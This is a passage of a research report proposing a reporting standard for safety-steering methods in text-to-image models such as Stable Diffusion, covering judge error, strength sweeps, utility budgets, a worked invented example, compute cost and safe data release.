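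The CRG sweep also needs confidence intervals. Raising CRG's threshold should weaken the steering and so increase attack success, but attack success on P4D was 2.1%, 4.9%, 2.6% and 6.3% at thresholds of 0, 15, 30 and 45. The dip at 30, the setting used in the paper's main table, is probably partly luck.

Alam and colleagues did the most useful human check of a safety judge. Three people labelled 250 images. Measured against those labels, the two detectors together wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones, averaged over five kinds of content. The paper reports these errors for each kind of content but not for each method. Na and colleagues used NudeNet both to steer STG and to judge its images, so they rescored the images with an unrelated detector. STG still scored better than the other methods.

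The biggest gap in reporting is utility on benign prompts close to the unsafe concept. Both Na and colleagues and Choi and colleagues test whether removing Van Gogh's style damages other painters' styles, which is the right kind of test. For nudity, however, they measure utility only on general prompts, so neither paper shows how its method affects requests for a classical statue or a swimmer.

### A proposed reporting standard

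The seven items below are this report's own proposal, not an established standard.

1. Include the unsteered model and a simple prompting baseline. In SteerScope, prompting was hard for activation methods to beat. For an image model, the baseline can be a fixed negative prompt at several scales. For a language model, it can be a short instruction to refuse dangerous requests, in a mild and a strict wording.
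2. Sweep the strength and print the raw points. Curves can cross, as the two negative prompts did in the sweep by Chang and colleagues. Use at least four nonzero strengths for the new method and its main rivals, continue until quality clearly deteriorates, and give every score at every strength. Measure utility both on unrelated prompts and on benign prompts near the unsafe concept.
3. Freeze one setting per method before the final test. Most of the settings that met Raj's strictest budget failed the capability check on new questions. State the selection prompts, the rule, the chosen value and how many settings each method got to try.
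4. Give the unsafe rate at fixed utility budgets. A single limit can hide a reversal, as the quality gates for CCS and Linear-AcT showed. Use losses of 1, 3 and 5 points, and always allow strength zero.
5. Measure the judge's errors separately for each method. A judge can miss more of one method's unsafe images than another's, as NudeNet seems to have done with RECELER+. Print the counts of human labels against judge labels, along with the judge's version, label list, threshold and any instructions.
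6. Give paired intervals for differences. Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Resample whole prompts, and report the interval for the difference from the strongest rival.
7. Publish per-prompt results. Averages alone can't explain conflicts between papers, such as the one over UCE's unsafe rate on MMA-Diffusion. Provide a file with one row per image, containing the prompt's identifier, the seed, the method, the strength, the judge's raw output and the utility score.

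### The standard filled in for an invented method

Suppose a laboratory has invented method M, which steers Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from nudity. Its paper could begin with a description of the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDIM sampler, 50 steps, guidance scale 7.5 |
| Unsafe test prompts | 1,000, one image each, same seeds for every method |
| Benign test prompts | 1,000 everyday captions; 500 prompts for statues, swimmers and medical drawings |
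| Utility | Percentage of TIFA-style questions answered correctly |
| Judge | NudeNet 3.4.2, six exposed body parts, score above 0.45 |
| Selection prompts | 300 unsafe and 300 benign, none of them in the test |
| Selection rule | Lowest unsafe rate with at most 5 points lost on either kind of benign prompt |
| Settings tried | Four for each method |
| Frozen settings | M at strength 3; negative prompt at scale 10 |

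The sweep on the test prompts comes next:

| Setting | Unsafe (%) ↓ | Utility, everyday ↑ | Utility, near nudity ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60 | 76.0 | 74.0 |
| Negative prompt, 5 | 41 | 75.4 | 73.2 |
| Negative prompt, 7.5 | 30 | 74.6 | 71.4 |
| Negative prompt, 10 | 22 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| Negative prompt, 15 | 11 | 70.2 | 64.9 |
| M, 1 | 44 | 75.9 | 73.1 |
| M, 2 | 25 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| M, 3 | 14 | 75.3 | 69.4 |
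| M, 4 | 9 | 74.6 | 65.8 |

The budgets apply to whichever kind of benign prompt suffers more. The laboratory picks the setting for each budget on the selection prompts and reports the test results:

| Maximum loss (points) | Negative prompt: unsafe (%) | M: unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 44 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 |
| 5 | 22 | 14 |

If the laboratory had used only everyday captions, M at strength 4 would have met the 3-point budget with an unsafe rate of 9%, against 22% for the negative prompt. That comparison would have left out a loss of 8.2 points on statues, swimmers and medical drawings.

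People then label images from 400 random test prompts at the two frozen settings, without knowing which method made each image:

| Human label and judge's label | M, strength 3 | Negative prompt, scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, flagged | 50 | 84 |
| Unsafe, missed | 22 | 24 |
| Safe, flagged | 6 | 4 |
| Safe, passed | 322 | 288 |
| Unsafe according to people (%) | 18.0 | 27.0 |

NudeNet detects 69% of M's unsafe images and 78% of the negative prompt's. This difference could be due to chance, but the laboratory doesn't have to assume that NudeNet is equally sensitive for both methods, because people also labelled images from each. By their labels, 58 prompts give an unsafe image only with the negative prompt and 22 only with M, so M's unsafe rate is 9.0 points lower (95% interval 4.7 to 13.3). NudeNet's labels for all 1,000 prompts give a similar difference of 8.0 points (5.5 to 10.5).

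The paper can now claim that M is safer than a negative prompt for developers who accept a loss of about 5 points. It should add that M's measured loss near nudity was 4.6 points, with an interval from 3.5 to 5.7, so the true loss may slightly exceed the budget. At the 1-point budget, M measured 3 points less safe than the negative prompt (−0.4 to 6.4), which is weak evidence that the negative prompt is safer there. The comparisons at 1 and 3 points also depend on NudeNet alone, because people labelled only outputs from the frozen settings.

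### Adding a method from another paper

Suppose another laboratory later tests method P with the same base model, prompts, judge and utility score. It can add P to M's plot in three steps:

1. Compare the two papers' results for the unsteered model. If one laboratory gets 60% unsafe images and the other gets 61%, the setups probably match. If the other gets 75%, something differs, and the curves shouldn't share a plot until someone finds out what.
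2. Plot P's raw points and find its safest setting within each budget.
3. Match the per-prompt files by prompt identifier and compute a paired interval for the difference between P and M.

Papers often fail the check in step 1. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 3,000 COCO captions, Na and colleagues measured an FID of 23.22, while Kumar and colleagues measured 37.35. That difference is more than twice the difference between the best method (22.00) and the worst (28.39) in Na and colleagues' table.

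STG has an FID of 22.0 in its own paper and 65.4 in the tests by Choi and colleagues, mainly because one group compared STG's images with photographs and the other compared them with the unsteered model's images. Papers can also use different versions of a benchmark under the same name. Na and colleagues attribute the difference between their SAFREE results and the original ones to different versions of the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

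Some mismatches are repairable if the authors have published enough detail:

| What differs | Can both methods go on one plot? |
|---|---|
| Base model | No. Run one method on the other's base model. |
| Sampler or guidance scale | No. Rerun one method. |
| Prompt set | Only on the prompts that both papers used. |
| Images per prompt | Yes, with per-image results. Use the same number from each. |
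| Judge's threshold or label list | Yes, with raw detector outputs. Apply one rule to both. |
| Judge | Yes, with the images or a way to regenerate them. Score both with one judge. |
| FID's reference set or sample size | Only after recomputing it from the images. |

The share of unsafe images that a method removes depends on the prompts, so dividing each unsafe rate by the unsteered model's rate doesn't make results from different prompt sets comparable. In Yu and Moon's tests, SLD-strong removed 54% of the unsafe images on I2P but only 33% on Ring-A-Bell.

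A combined score makes it harder to add a method to an existing comparison. Alam and colleagues rescale FID by the best and worst values among the compared methods, so adding one can change the others' scores. Their robustness score is also hard to interpret. It equals $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning, so a method that loses no safety gets 0.5. If $\Delta$ is in percentage points, as their safety formula suggests, a rise of 3 points lowers the score to 0.05. Reporting the raw FID and unsafe rates lets readers work around both problems.

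### Methods without a strength setting

Researchers who edit a model can usually still produce a curve. Na and colleagues did so for DUO, a method that retrains the image model, by repeating the training with five values of one weight. Each point on such a curve requires a separate training run.

Measuring the tradeoff at several saved checkpoints takes less compute than training a separate model for each point. Kumar and colleagues needed about 72 GPU-hours for a training run and saved a checkpoint every ten epochs. Testing one checkpoint on all the I2P prompts took two hours, so testing five would take about ten hours with no extra training. However, an early checkpoint may be a half-trained model instead of a gently steered one, so a run designed for mild steering might preserve more utility at the same unsafe rate. Authors should therefore report whether their points come from checkpoints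 or separate runs.

If training produces a small add-on to the weights, as it does for Kumar and colleagues, authors could also multiply the add-on by 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. This produces intermediate models with almost no extra computation, though each still needs testing. If none of these options works, authors can report a single point and compare it with the full curves of competing methods.

Edited models also need testing after fine-tuning, though run-time methods may not. Users often fine-tune open models for a new style or subject, and Alam and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can bring unsafe images back. If the authors expect users to fine-tune the model, they should report the unsafe rate before and after a stated round of fine-tuning.

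### Computing cost, and a version for small laboratories

Choi and colleagues timed several methods on one L40S GPU. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image took 3.2 seconds with a negative prompt, 4.8 with CRG and 11.6 with TraSCE. If method M were as fast as CRG, generating the 27,900 images in the invented example, including those for the selection prompts, would take about 30 GPU-hours. Testing another rival method at four strengths would add about 17 hours at CRG's speed or 40 at TraSCE's. Each person would need a little over an hour to label images by hand, at five seconds per image.

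This is affordable for many groups, but not for all of them or for much slower models. A smaller version could use:

- three strengths of the new method, three of the prompting baseline, and the unsteered model;
- 300 unsafe and 200 benign test prompts, with half of the benign ones near the unsafe concept;
- 100 prompts of each kind for selection;
- 100 human-labelled images per method, at the frozen settings only;
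- the same per-prompt file as the full version.

Generating the images would take about five GPU-hours at the same speeds. The main drawback is lower precision. NudeNet's margin of error for the 8-point difference between M and the negative prompt would grow from ±2.5 to about ±4.6 points, which is small enough to detect that difference but not a 4-point one. With 100 human labels, M's unsafe rate of 18% would have a margin of about ±7.5 points. That is precise enough to reveal a judge that misses most unsafe images, but not to detect a modest difference between methods.

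If even this takes too many resources, a paper should drop the per-prompt file last, because other researchers can extend it with more prompts, strengths or labels. Published files also save computing time later, since a laboratory that uses the same setup can take the curves for competing methods from earlier papers and use its own compute for the new method.

### Publishing results without spreading unsafe images

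Per-prompt results are useful only if others can check them, but a public archive of pornographic or violent images could cause harm. The NeurIPS conference asks authors to describe their safeguards when they release data with a high risk of misuse. Na and colleagues answer that they will provide such data "with appropriate safeguards", but they give no details.

Authors can avoid most of the problem by publishing different data for benign and unsafe prompts. For benign prompts, they can usually publish all the images after checking them, which lets others recompute FID, CLIP score and question-based scores. For unsafe prompts, they can publish the seeds and the detector's complete output for each image, including every body part it found and the confidence score. Others can then apply a different threshold or label list without seeing the images.

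Researchers who want to use a new judge need the images. If they have the code, prompts and seeds, they can regenerate them, though different hardware may change some details. They should first run the original judge on the regenerated images to check that its labels mostly match the published ones. If the model isn't public, the authors could share images with researchers who agree to restrictions on storage and use. Nobody should share sexual images that appear to show a child, even under such an agreement. Possessing them is a crime in many countries.

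Attackers can also use a per-prompt file to see which prompts still work. This adds little risk for public prompt sets and open models, because an attacker could run the same test. For newly discovered attacks, authors can publish identifiers and results but withhold the prompt text.

### The risk of freezing poor benchmarks

A reporting standard could make bad measures permanent. If every paper had to report FID on COCO and NudeNet's unsafe rate on I2P, researchers would tune their methods to those metrics and have little reason to look for damage they don't measure.

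For this reason, the proposal specifies what authors disclose but leaves the choice of benchmark to them. Authors who switch to a better measure can report the old one beside it for a few years, so readers can compare new results with earlier ones. Saved outputs also make it easier to replace a judge. Alam and colleagues used LLaVA-Guard instead of Q16 because of evidence that Q16 is unreliable. If earlier authors had kept their images or published their seeds, others could rescore the older methods with LLaVA-Guard.

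The budgets are harder to protect, because a method can stay within 5 points on a question-based score while ruining faces if none of the questions are about faces. Authors who notice damage like this should add a measure for it and apply the budget to that measure too, even if their own method then exceeds the budget.
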